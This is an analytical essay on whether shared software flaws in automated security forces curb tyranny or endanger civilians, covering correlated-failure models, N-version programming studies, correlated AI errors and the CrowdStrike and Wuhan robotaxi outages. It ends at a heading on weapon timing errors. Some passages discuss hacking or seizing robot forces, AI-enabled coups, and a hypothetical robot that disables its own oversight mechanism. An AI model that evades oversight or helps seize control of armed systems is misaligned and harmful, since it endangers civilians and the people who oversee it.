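# Shared Flaws in Automated Security Forces: A Check on Tyranny or a Danger to Civilians

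## Human enforcers, automated forces and the two arguments about shared flaws

An automated force is a police, security or military unit whose machines select and carry out coercive acts, such as detaining or shooting people, with few or no human enforcers. No government has yet replaced its whole police or army with one, but several countries are handing parts of the work to machines. Writers who have asked what would happen if a ruler completed the change usually answer that the ruler would become much harder to restrain or remove, because machines do not refuse orders.

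The machines would probably run copies of the same software and so share the same mistakes. A single mistake could halt the whole force or turn it on people whom nobody meant it to harm. Some people therefore see shared flaws as a remaining check on tyranny, while others see them as a danger to civilians.

### Why rulers have needed people

A ruler needs other people to arrest a crowd, and those people can refuse, desert or ask for more money. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and other political scientists built a theory of political survival around this kind of dependence. They call everyone with some say in who rules the selectorate, and the members whose support the ruler needs to stay in power the winning coalition. The ruler keeps the coalition's support by giving its members goods, and those who carry out violence for the ruler have an obvious claim to a share of them.

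Heather Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons, argued on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that such weapons could end this dependence. Most of the debate at the time concerned war between states, but Roff looked at domestic use. She expected the weapons to spread, by open sale or on the black market, to states that could not build them. An authoritarian government would have strong reasons to buy them, since weapons linked to facial recognition and to records of people's movements and online activity could find and attack opponents without a large police force. The machines would need no pay, status or policy concessions. Roff also made the much stronger claim that a ruler with such a force could intimidate the members of the winning coalition, whose support earlier rulers had to buy.

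Roff considered two objections. The first is that rulers also need bureaucracies, which consist of people who want something in return. She granted this but replied that the past is a poor guide, because every past system of oppression relied on human beings to terrorize the population. The reply is fair, but it means her own prediction has no precedent either. The second objection is that people eventually rise up against constant surveillance and terror. Roff answered only that whether they do depends on the type of regime, its technology and its access to free resources or foreign aid.

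A reader's comment under the post describes a nearer-term version in which riot-control robots still need human operators. There could be fewer operators than there are riot police now, they would face no physical danger, and digital records would make them easier to supervise. They could also work from a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could manage many unarmed operators. On this account, a ruler would benefit a good deal well before any machine acts alone.

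Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, gives an example of refusal from 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly building. Staff and members of parliament barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire. One soldier pointed a rifle at an opposition spokeswoman who had grabbed it, then backed off when she asked whether he was ashamed. Tokson, a law professor, argues that an automated system would have followed its orders. He adds that automation reduces the number of officers a commander must win over, in the extreme case to none, and removes people who might report abuses. His claim about hesitation concerns soldiers in democracies, like those in Seoul, and applies less to troops whom a dictator has picked for their loyalty.

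Rulers have long tried to make their enforcers less likely to refuse orders. The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* mentions the old practice of recruiting enforcers from a different ethnic group than the people they police. According to the political scientist Minxin Pei, whose work Weber (2025) discusses in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, China's ruling party keeps several rival security agencies so that none becomes indispensable. Both methods reduce rulers' dependence on enforcers without ending it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could end it, because a leader could replace staff with systems loyal to one person. The report says this would require AI far more capable than the systems of its time, and it does not expect such loyalty by default, since there will be pressure to make government systems follow the law.

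One commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that machines can't substitute for consent, because no practical number of robots can secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the owner is prepared to kill or expel the inhabitants. Another points out that the disagreement then depends on how willing the ruler is to do that.

### How far automation has gone by 2026

Police and military machines can usefully be classified by who decides on the coercive act. Many machines only watch, search or warn, and a person decides whether to stop anyone. When a machine is steered remotely, an operator chooses the target and gives the command. A machine acts alone when it selects the target and carries out the act with no further human decision. A force is fully automated only if its machines act alone, though the comment under Roff's post shows why remote steering matters too.

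Chinese police mostly use machines that advise officers. Weber writes that software can search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie and suggest where to send patrols. Robots are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone, in line with the police maxim "digital assistants, not digital deciders". Tokson reports that some Chinese police robots knock suspects over or fire a net to immobilize them. He does not say whether an officer gives the order, so his account may be compatible with Weber's.

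Hangzhou, for example, put 15 traffic robots on duty on 1 May 2026. Each is 1.88 metres tall, moves on wheels, and warns riders who have no helmet or who cross the stop line. If a rider ignores three reminders, the system sends a record to a police centre, according to People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026). A human officer there decides what follows, because Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers and not to equipment, as Popa explains in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (2026). By August the manufacturer counted nearly 50 such robots in about eight cities and expected almost 200 by the end of the year, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). The robots can reasonably be called autonomous, since they move between set positions without remote control, but they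 have no gun or power of arrest, and as enforcers they only advise. Still, one company makes them, and police teams monitor and dispatch them through a central platform. A fully automated force might well share both features.

Chinese cities have gone further with coercion that doesn't require robots. In March 2025 Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, and chose Wuyishan and Yichang to use it first. People there still set the goals and approve crucial decisions. Weber describes a hypothetical case in which this kind of software bars everyone who attended a protest from public transport for two days. It would need only access to accounts and tickets. He also expects robots to begin arresting dissidents, which would be a much larger change.

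In the United States the fastest growth is in drones that fly to emergency calls and send back video. Lipton (2026), in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*, describes police departments seeking to start such programmes. According to the article's text on Techdirt's *drone as first responder* page, more than 1,000 police, fire and other public safety agencies had received the necessary federal waivers by February 2026, after the government simplified the process in April 2025. It had granted only 976 in the seven years before. Agencies with a waiver may not have started a programme.

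American police have also used a robot to kill. In 2016, officers in Dallas used one to detonate explosives during a standoff with a sniper, which Har and Lauer (2022) describe in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* as the first such case. The decision to kill was the officers' own. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) argues in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that no US law protects residents from police use of armed drones and robots.

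Ground patrol robots have been less successful. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* reports at least 21 deployments of security robots in the United States since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. In Dublin, Ohio, a robot patrolled a downtown park for less than ten months without identifying a criminal incident or leading to an arrest. Its maker, Knightscope, has since bought a company that supplies human guards. These results suggest that robots are unlikely to replace street police soon.

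Armed forces are closer to using machines that act alone. Diplomats use the term autonomous weapons for systems that can select and engage targets without further human intervention (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*), but there is no agreed definition, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). Reports of their use need some care because one writer may call a drone autonomous when another would call it remotely steered. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports growing deployment, mainly of drones, in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Talks in Geneva on limiting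 autonomous weapons ended in November with a weak agreement that leaves open whether any future rules will bind states. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

The machines that come closest to acting alone belong to armies, while those that deal with civilians every day mostly watch and warn. A ruler who wanted an automated force at home would have to give that much autonomy to machines that deal with civilians.

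### One flaw in many machines

If every front door in a block of flats has the same model of electronic lock, a dead battery affects one tenant, but software that mishandles 29 February affects every tenant on the same morning. The software problem is a common-mode failure, meaning the failure of many units at once from one shared cause, such as the same bug, model, data or server. The locks form a homogeneous fleet, a set of machines that run the same software or model and so share its flaws. Buying from two manufacturers would make the fleet less homogeneous, but both makes of lock could still fail together if they depended on one server.

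How the locks fail matters as much as how many of them fail. In a stopping failure, units cease to act, as when the locks go dead and the doors stay shut, or when a patrol robot freezes at its post. In a misdirected failure, units keep acting but against the wrong people or in the wrong way, as when the locks admit strangers and keep out tenants, or when a patrol robot detains everyone who wears a certain colour of jacket. Stopping is usually the milder of the two, but it leaves people who rely on the same force without its protection against robbery.

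Both kinds of failure can happen by accident. Someone can also cause them on purpose with an exploit, which is a working method of using a software flaw to make a system do what its owner does not intend. An exploit can be used for disablement, which means making a force stop, or for seizure, which means taking command of it. Seizure gives the wider power, since whoever commands a force can also order it to stand still, while someone who can only crash the machines cannot send them anywhere. A flaw that is good enough for disablement may therefore be useless for seizure. If a flaw allows both, anyone who finds it, including an opponent of the regime, can choose whether to stop the force or take command of it.

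### The two arguments

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* contains the hopeful view in brief: its author suspects that governments may soon find mass protests easy to ignore, while individual hackers or saboteurs can still disrupt large systems. Spelled out, this becomes what we can call the check argument:

1. The machines of an automated force run the same software, so a flaw in one is a flaw in all or most of them.
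2. Opponents of the ruler can find such a flaw and build a working exploit before the operators close it.
3. With the exploit they can stop enough of the force, for long enough, that the ruler cannot coerce people when it counts.
4. A ruler whose force has stopped will fall, and a ruler who knows that it could stop will show restraint.

The conclusion is that shared flaws preserve some of the check that human enforcers used to provide.

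The worry about civilians starts in the same place. Weber considers a robot that learns to cut corners and disables the mechanism meant to oversee it, and asks what would happen if the same thing occurred in the software of an entire city or province. A fault of that kind needs no enemy. The danger argument covers both accidents and attacks:

1. The machines of an automated force run the same software, so a flaw in one is a flaw in all or most of them.
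2. A faulty update, or a command from someone who has broken into the system, can reach all or most of the machines before anyone halts it.
3. Some of these faults and commands will misdirect the machines, where others would only stop them.
4. The machines are armed and work among civilians, and few human enforcers are present to notice the error and hold back.

The conclusion is that shared flaws expose civilians to harm from many machines at once. The hostile command in the second premise might come from a foreign state or coup plotters. Forethought lists hacking deployed military robots as one route to a coup.

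The first premise is the same in both lists. If it is false, both arguments fail. A government that diversifies its machines to protect civilians also makes the machines harder for its opponents to stop. Forethought advises governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers to protect against coups. If the check argument is right, a dictator who took the same advice would be safer from dissidents. Both conclusions can be true, since the same force could be vulnerable to sabotage by dissidents one year and to a disastrous update the next.

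Most of these premises can be tested, though much of the evidence has to come from systems other than automated forces. The first depends partly on what governments buy. Weber reports that Chinese cities and provinces have used different suppliers, whose systems do not always work together, but that the authorities are now connecting them. One data-sharing project covers Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, home to around 109 million people. Sharing data gives these systems a common source of error even if their software differs. The second premise of the check argument can be tested against records of how long software flaws stay secret and usable, and who has exploited them. The third can be tested against past outages, which show how much of a fleet one fault can stop and how fast operators recover. Testing the second and third premises of the danger argument requires records of bad updates and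 of automated decisions that went wrong for many people at once, including whether the systems stopped or carried on.

The fourth premise of each argument is harder to test. Soldiers have sometimes stopped obeying their rulers, but they did so by choice, so the claim that a regime would fall in the same way if its robots crashed is an inference from a different kind of event. No one has seen a fully automated force go wrong in a crowded city, so estimates of the harm have to start from smaller accidents and from weapons used in war. Historical records also cannot settle how many civilian lives a chance of ending a tyranny is worth.

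## How likely a whole force is to fail together

Both arguments assume that a flaw in one machine is shared by all or most of the others. But machines that share a flaw may not all fail at the same time. The chance that they will depends on how strongly their failures are correlated, and even a weak correlation matters a great deal in a large force.

### The average day and the worst day

Suppose a force has n machines and each fails on a given day with probability p. On average, np machines fail per day, whether they fail separately or together, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Correlation changes only how much the daily count varies around that average.

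Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two machines. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same days. The variance of the number of failures, which is the square of the standard deviation, is then

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent machines. The term (n − 1)r comes from pairing each machine with the n − 1 others, since each correlated pair adds variance. A large force has so many pairs that even a small r accounts for most of the variance.

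In a force of 10,000 machines, each with a 0.001 probability of failing on a given day, about 10 fail on an average day. If they fail independently, the standard deviation is just over 3, and a day with 25 failures should occur less than once in fifty years. The probability of all 10,000 failing on the same day would be 0.001 to the power of 10,000, which is effectively zero.

Reliability engineers can represent shared causes with the simple beta-factor model. A share b of each unit's failure probability comes from a common cause that makes every unit fail at once, and the rest comes from causes particular to that unit. If each unit fails with probability p a day, the whole force fails together with probability bp a day. With b = 0.1, this is 0.0001. About 9 machines fail on an ordinary day, and the whole force fails on roughly one day in 10,000, so the average is still 10 failures a day.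 The standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 100. Over ten years, the chance of at least one total failure is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^3,652, or about 31%.

The value b = 0.1 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on b. The chance of a total failure within ten years is under 4% with b = 0.01 and about 84% with b = 0.5. A ruler would find it hard to learn b from maintenance records, because nine failures a day look much like ten. Even a force with b = 0.1 has a 96% chance of getting through its first year without a total failure.

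Another limitation of the beta-factor model is that its common cause always stops the whole force, while real faults often affect only part of a fleet. A cause that stopped a random half of the force, four times as often as the common cause above, would produce nearly the same r and the same variance. But the force would lose half its machines about once every seven years and never fail completely. Calculating the chance of total failure therefore requires knowing how much of the force each cause stops, as well as the variance.

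Robots that run identical software will not necessarily fail together, because a flaw has no effect until something triggers it. If all 10,000 patrol robots in a force mistake a folded red umbrella for a rifle, only the few that encounter one will fail on a given day. But a date, a software update, a message from a central server or a deliberate attack can trigger a flaw in every robot at once. A realistic value of b depends on how many of these shared triggers the force is exposed to.

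### Whether separately written programs fail separately

One remedy is to have several teams write the software independently. A force could install several of the programs in each machine and combine their outputs by vote, which is called N-version programming, or it could give different programs to different machines. Both approaches work well only if the programs tend to fail on different occasions.

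In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on one million more.

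Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed. Every common fault found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching at one university does not explain the result. Some of the mistakes were subtle. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for only one of the two angles at which this happens.

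The experiment had limits. It used a single problem, the longest program had about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than theory predicts, but they did not conclude that it is useless. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to some supporters of the method who attacked even this conclusion.

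There was already a theoretical reason to expect such a result. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers and asked what share of them would write a program that fails on a given input. Call this share the difficulty of the input. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with a probability equal to the difficulty squared. Averaging over all inputs gives

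probability that both fail = p² + variance of the difficulty

If two programs failed independently, the probability of both failing would be p² alone. Separately written programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which is rarely true. Dividing the variance of the difficulty by p(1 − p) gives r in the earlier formula.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin shows tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely and both coins are always under the same one, each coin shows tails half the time. But both show tails together with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected of independent coins, even though neither coin influences the other.

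Inputs that many programs get wrong can greatly increase the number of versions needed for a reliable vote. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, but a few inputs cause up to a tenth of all programs to fail. Five voting versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but with these hard inputs it takes seventeen. If some inputs cause more than half of all programs to fail, adding versions can make the vote less reliable. Eckhardt and Lee made up these difficulty figures because no one had measured any.

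Their model assumes that all programmers draw on the same methods. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends it to teams that deliberately use different methods, and shows that this lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. In practice, it is hard to find methods that really differ.

Programs written by different AI systems can still fail together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents from several companies, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entrance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of them made the same error when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given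 size. They used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. Switching company or language often made no difference to which inputs a program failed on.

Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But more than half of the 387 came from one very bad program, which the other two programs in its group could outvote. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, almost as many as a typical faulty program on its own. Voting therefore removed isolated errors but not shared ones. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern on 224 problems with twelve models. Programs from different models were more varied than programs from one model, but they still failed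 on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

A government could not easily check how independently its own versions fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. In the example above, a total failure comes once in 27 years on average, so testing would have to run far longer than that or fit the same variety of events into a shorter laboratory test.

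### The dispute over software monocultures

Those experiments concern accidental errors. Security specialists have had a similar argument about attacks, starting with office computers. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture, like a field planted with one variety of crop. Windows then made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because their makers could be fairly sure what the next computer would be running. Geer and colleagues argued that spare machines protect against random breakdowns, but that only different kinds of machine protect against an attack that can also reach the spares.

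Bruce Schneier co-wrote a paper warning that computers running the same software can fail together, but he later qualified the argument. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) points out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, networks and defences. The Storm worm, for example, infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. This objection is weaker for an automated force, because its owner would probably configure every machine alike. Schneier's other objections apply better. A second system needs its own experts, and one system run by experts may be safer than two run by less skilled people. Two systems also provide far less diversity than the hundreds of varieties that protect a traditional potato crop. Bradner (2004) had similarly noted that with ten unrelated vendors, a flaw would endanger only about a tenth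 of an organisation, but that it would be hard to find more than three.

Suppose the 10,000 machines are split equally between two designs, each with its own common cause of failure that strikes with probability 0.0001 a day. If these causes are independent, the chance of a total failure within ten years falls from 31% to about 0.004%. If a tenth of each design's common failures also hit the other design, the chance is about 3.6%. The chance of losing at least half the force at some point in those ten years rises from 31% to about 50%, because either design can fail. The average number of machine failures stays the same.

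So "little better than one" is too pessimistic about total failure, but fair if half a force could do the damage. Opponents who need to stop nearly every machine would now need two exploits. Civilians would be less exposed to an error by the whole force but more exposed to one by half of it, and 5,000 armed machines acting on a wrong order would be catastrophic in any city.

The US Air Force faced the choice in 2007, when it planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. A workshop of experts considered the risks, and Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, contains the findings that he and Ken Birman drew from it. (This is Fred Schneider of Cornell University, not the Bruce Schneier of the 2003 report.) They separate three kinds of attack:

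- Configuration attacks use mistakes in how someone has set up a machine. Uniformity helps here, because experts can prepare one setup carefully and install it everywhere.
- Technology attacks use errors in the software itself. Uniformity makes these worse, since one exploit works on every machine.
- Trust attacks use the access that machines grant one another. Diversity can make these worse, because it gives an intruder more kinds of machine to try, and one success may open the rest.

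The workshop participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common, though they had no data to confirm this. Birman and Schneider therefore advised the Air Force to adopt uniform software and then add artificial diversity. Each copy of a program can randomly arrange its memory differently and still do the same job. An exploit that relies on finding something at a particular place in memory then usually fails and crashes the program. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) describes this combination as a very sensible defence.

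With artificial diversity, many attempts to hijack an automated force would crash its machines instead. This protects civilians from hijacked machines while leaving opponents a way to stop the force, which is close to what a supporter of both arguments would want. Birman and Schneider saw the crashes as a serious drawback, since armed forces need their systems to stay available. The method also doesn't prevent errors of judgement. Copies with differently arranged memories still compute the same answer, so they would all mistake the umbrella for a rifle.

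### Correlated errors between AI models

Errors of judgement are likely to matter more as machines rely on AI models to interpret what they see. A ruler might try to avoid shared errors by buying models from several companies. Researchers have measured how much this helps, but mainly with language models answering text questions, not with robots' vision or control systems.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, with more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies. Pairs of more accurate models also made more similar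 mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure that adjusts for chance agreement, and also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

This is reasonably good evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, but flawed test questions may explain part of the rise. Some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong official answer, and good models may agree on a defensible answer and be marked wrong together. As models improve, these questions make up a larger share of their remaining errors.

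Models whose errors are more correlated do not necessarily fail together more often. Suppose two models each err on 20% of cases, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. Both err on about 9% of cases. If each model's error rate falls to 2% while the correlation doubles to 0.6, both err on only about 1.2%. But the second model now errs on about 61% of the cases the first gets wrong, up from 44%. Better models would therefore make the force fail less often, but a second supplier would give less protection against the failures that remain.

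Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in an earlier study. Much stronger models have since replaced these. The comparison also probably exaggerates the gap, because the human forecasters answered different questions and a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, which creates some correlation even among quite different forecasters. Still, consulting three companies' models gave Spiro little more information than consulting one.

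AI models also resemble one another in choices that have no wrong answer. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to make choices such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. For all 16 models, two copies of the same model gave the same answer more often than two people did, even with no reason to match. When the task was to choose differently from a partner, copies of a model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies did, but still more often than people. The models could explain why an obscure answer was best, but they often chose the same obscure answer.

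Human officers covering several exits of a square without radio contact will usually spread out. Copies of one model might crowd the same exit, if they behave in the street as they do in this experiment. Telling each copy to list many options and pick one at random improved the results, so the problem can be partly fixed. A central dispatcher could also assign positions, but every machine would then depend on it.

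### What a force can diversify, and at what cost

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call it "monoculture collapse" when AI agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. An automated force could have a similar problem at several layers, and variety at one layer does not make the others varied.

| Layer | What variety guards against | What the versions may still share | Main cost |
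|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Errors peculiar to one developer's model | Training data, and many of the same mistakes | Separate testing, and use of models that are worse than the best |
| Operating system | A crash or exploit that works on only one system | Network standards and widely used code | Separate experts and lost economies of scale |
| Sensors | Conditions that blind one type, such as fog for cameras | The program that combines the readings | More parts, weight and calibration |
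| Data | A wrong entry in one watchlist or map | The original records behind the copies | Duplicate collection, and conflicts when lists disagree |
| Command servers | The loss or capture of one control centre | The source of the orders | Slower coordination and more people in command |

The cost of writing software used to be a strong argument against variety. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N independent versions cost about N times as much as one, but that AI has made each much cheaper. The experiment by Ron and colleagues shows that these cheaper versions can share many of their errors. Testing, training and spare parts for several types of machine also remain expensive. A government worried about attack by a rival state might pay for them anyway, so that one exploit reaches only part of its force.

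Training data is hard to diversify because competing AI companies use overlapping public data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the reasoning of Eckhardt and Lee to two AI models, one that writes software and one that checks it for flaws. A flaw gets through if the first model makes it and the second misses it. The probability of this is the product of their average error rates plus the covariance between them, which is positive when the same cases are difficult for both models. Buying the second model from another company may therefore leave much of that covariance in place. Ghanem suggests measuring the overlap on known flaws instead of assuming that models from different suppliers fail independently, and adding checks that do not learn from data, such as mathematical proofs that a program satisfies a stated rule.

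Such checks work only for rules that someone can state exactly. A proof could show that a robot never fires without an authenticated order, but it could hardly show that the robot never mistakes an umbrella for a rifle. A proof also cannot show that the rule itself is bad. If a ministry gives three suppliers the same faulty definition of a dangerous crowd, all three may build machines that apply it perfectly, and the differences between the machines' software will not protect the people in the crowd.

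Shared records can also make systems from different suppliers fail together. If a police database wrongly lists someone as a fugitive and every linked system copies the entry, having several suppliers does not protect that person.

A ruler's most awkward choice is how to set up the command servers. Backup servers are easy to add, but they protect only against the loss of a server. If they all accept the same orders and passwords, a false order still reaches every machine. To prevent that, the ruler would have to divide the force among several commands, each able to refuse an order or act without the others. This resembles the old practice of keeping rival security agencies and has the same drawback, because each command would need people the ruler trusts. Needing fewer such people was one of the main attractions of an automated force.

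## When one faulty update reaches every machine

A faulty software update can reach every machine in a fleet within minutes, so it is one of the most likely causes of simultaneous failure in an automated force. The best evidence about such failures comes from office computers, driverless taxis and conventional weapons. It supports the fear that a whole fleet might stop at once much more strongly than the fear that it might attack people at once.

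### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike is an American company whose Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon, called the sensor, runs on each customer's machine. In 2024 CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. New code went to the company's own staff first, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Descriptions of new attack methods, which CrowdStrike classed as data rather than code, went to all customers at once because attackers change their methods quickly.

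CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a miscount. In February 2024, a new version of the sensor added a feature to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which programs exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs to compare with each attack description, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

The miscount did no harm as long as nothing used the 21st input. Every test file had a wildcard, which matches anything, in that position, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. The feature passed 12 automated test cases and a stress test. Four attack descriptions released in March and April worked normally for the same reason. CrowdStrike also ran each new description through a checking program, but its checks were based on the assumption that the sensor would receive all 21 inputs.

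One of the two descriptions released on 19 July had a real criterion in the 21st position. The sensor therefore tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and instead read whatever came next in memory, which was not a valid address. When an ordinary program makes this mistake, Windows can usually close it and keep running. But part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where the same mistake crashes the whole computer.

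According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company trusted the release because of the tests in March, the checking program and the earlier successes. These were much weaker evidence than they seemed, because none had tested the 21st input.

The release began at 04:09 UTC, and CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. It didn't affect Macs or Linux machines. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, an average of about 109,000 for each minute of the release. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but most Windows machines don't run Falcon. A machine that ran Falcon with a recent sensor avoided the fault only if it was offline. The release began just after midnight in New York, so many American office computers were probably off. A police force that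 works day and night would have more of its machines online.

### Why withdrawing the update did not repair the machines

When CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update, its servers stopped sending the bad file, but the crashed computers already had it on their disks. The sensor starts early when Windows starts, so that it can catch malicious software that also starts early. A crashed computer could therefore restart, load the bad file and crash again before it could download the good one, so CrowdStrike might not be able to repair it remotely.

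CrowdStrike's customer alert, *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), recommended a restart first, since some computers would download the corrected file before crashing again. For the rest, someone had to start Windows in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need a recovery key.

Many customers had systems running again within hours. According to *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024), a CrowdStrike executive's statement to Congress, the company introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. By 29 July, about 99% of Windows sensors were back online. The number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete after ten days.

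Patrol robots could be harder to reach for repairs than office computers, which have people sitting near them. If 10,000 robots needed 15 minutes of hands-on repair each, 100 technicians would have to work 25 hours each, not counting travel to robots scattered across a country. A ruler who had replaced most of the police with machines might have few loyal technicians to send. The repair would be much faster if each robot could automatically return to a stored older version of its software.

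At a U.S. House hearing, Representative Swalwell recalled that the security company Symantec had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then built an automatic return to a working state and began releasing updates in stages. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for its attack descriptions only after its own failure in 2024. The makers of an automated force might learn even less from one another, because governments keep military failures secret.

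### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

A fleet can also stop without a faulty update. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) takes the figure from a traffic officer's video. The officer said passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some passengers stayed inside for nearly two hours.

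In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) describes a passenger whose taxi stopped on an elevated ring road. Customer service did not answer his calls. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. Police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped taxis.

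The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said they were still investigating. Baidu had made no public statement when Wang wrote. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central servers, because so many had stopped at once. The recorded message fits this explanation. But bad software can also stop many machines at once, as it did in the CrowdStrike failure, so the timing alone does not establish the cause.

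If Zhu is right, the cars may have had nothing wrong with them. Neither testing them one at a time nor checking their software before release would have revealed the problem. The relevant test would have been to cut the connection to a large part of the fleet and watch what the cars did. Zhu said they should have pulled over instead of stopping in a traffic lane.

A few weeks later the Chinese government suspended new permits for autonomous driving across the country (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, citing Bloomberg). Companies could not enlarge their fleets, begin new tests or enter more cities. The government could do this because it did not depend on the taxis. A ruler who had dismissed most of the human police would find it harder to suspend the machines that replaced them.

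Gioino compares Wuhan with a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that knocked out traffic signals. Waymo, an American company, had 800 to 1,000 robotaxis in the city. Its cars blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles, and police officers and other emergency workers had to move some of them. The shared trigger in that case was an event in the city that every car faced at about the same time.

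### Two weapons with timing errors

Weapons have also failed through shared flaws without a new update or a lost connection. In both cases below, the error was already in the software, and time passing or distance travelled in ordinary use exposed it.

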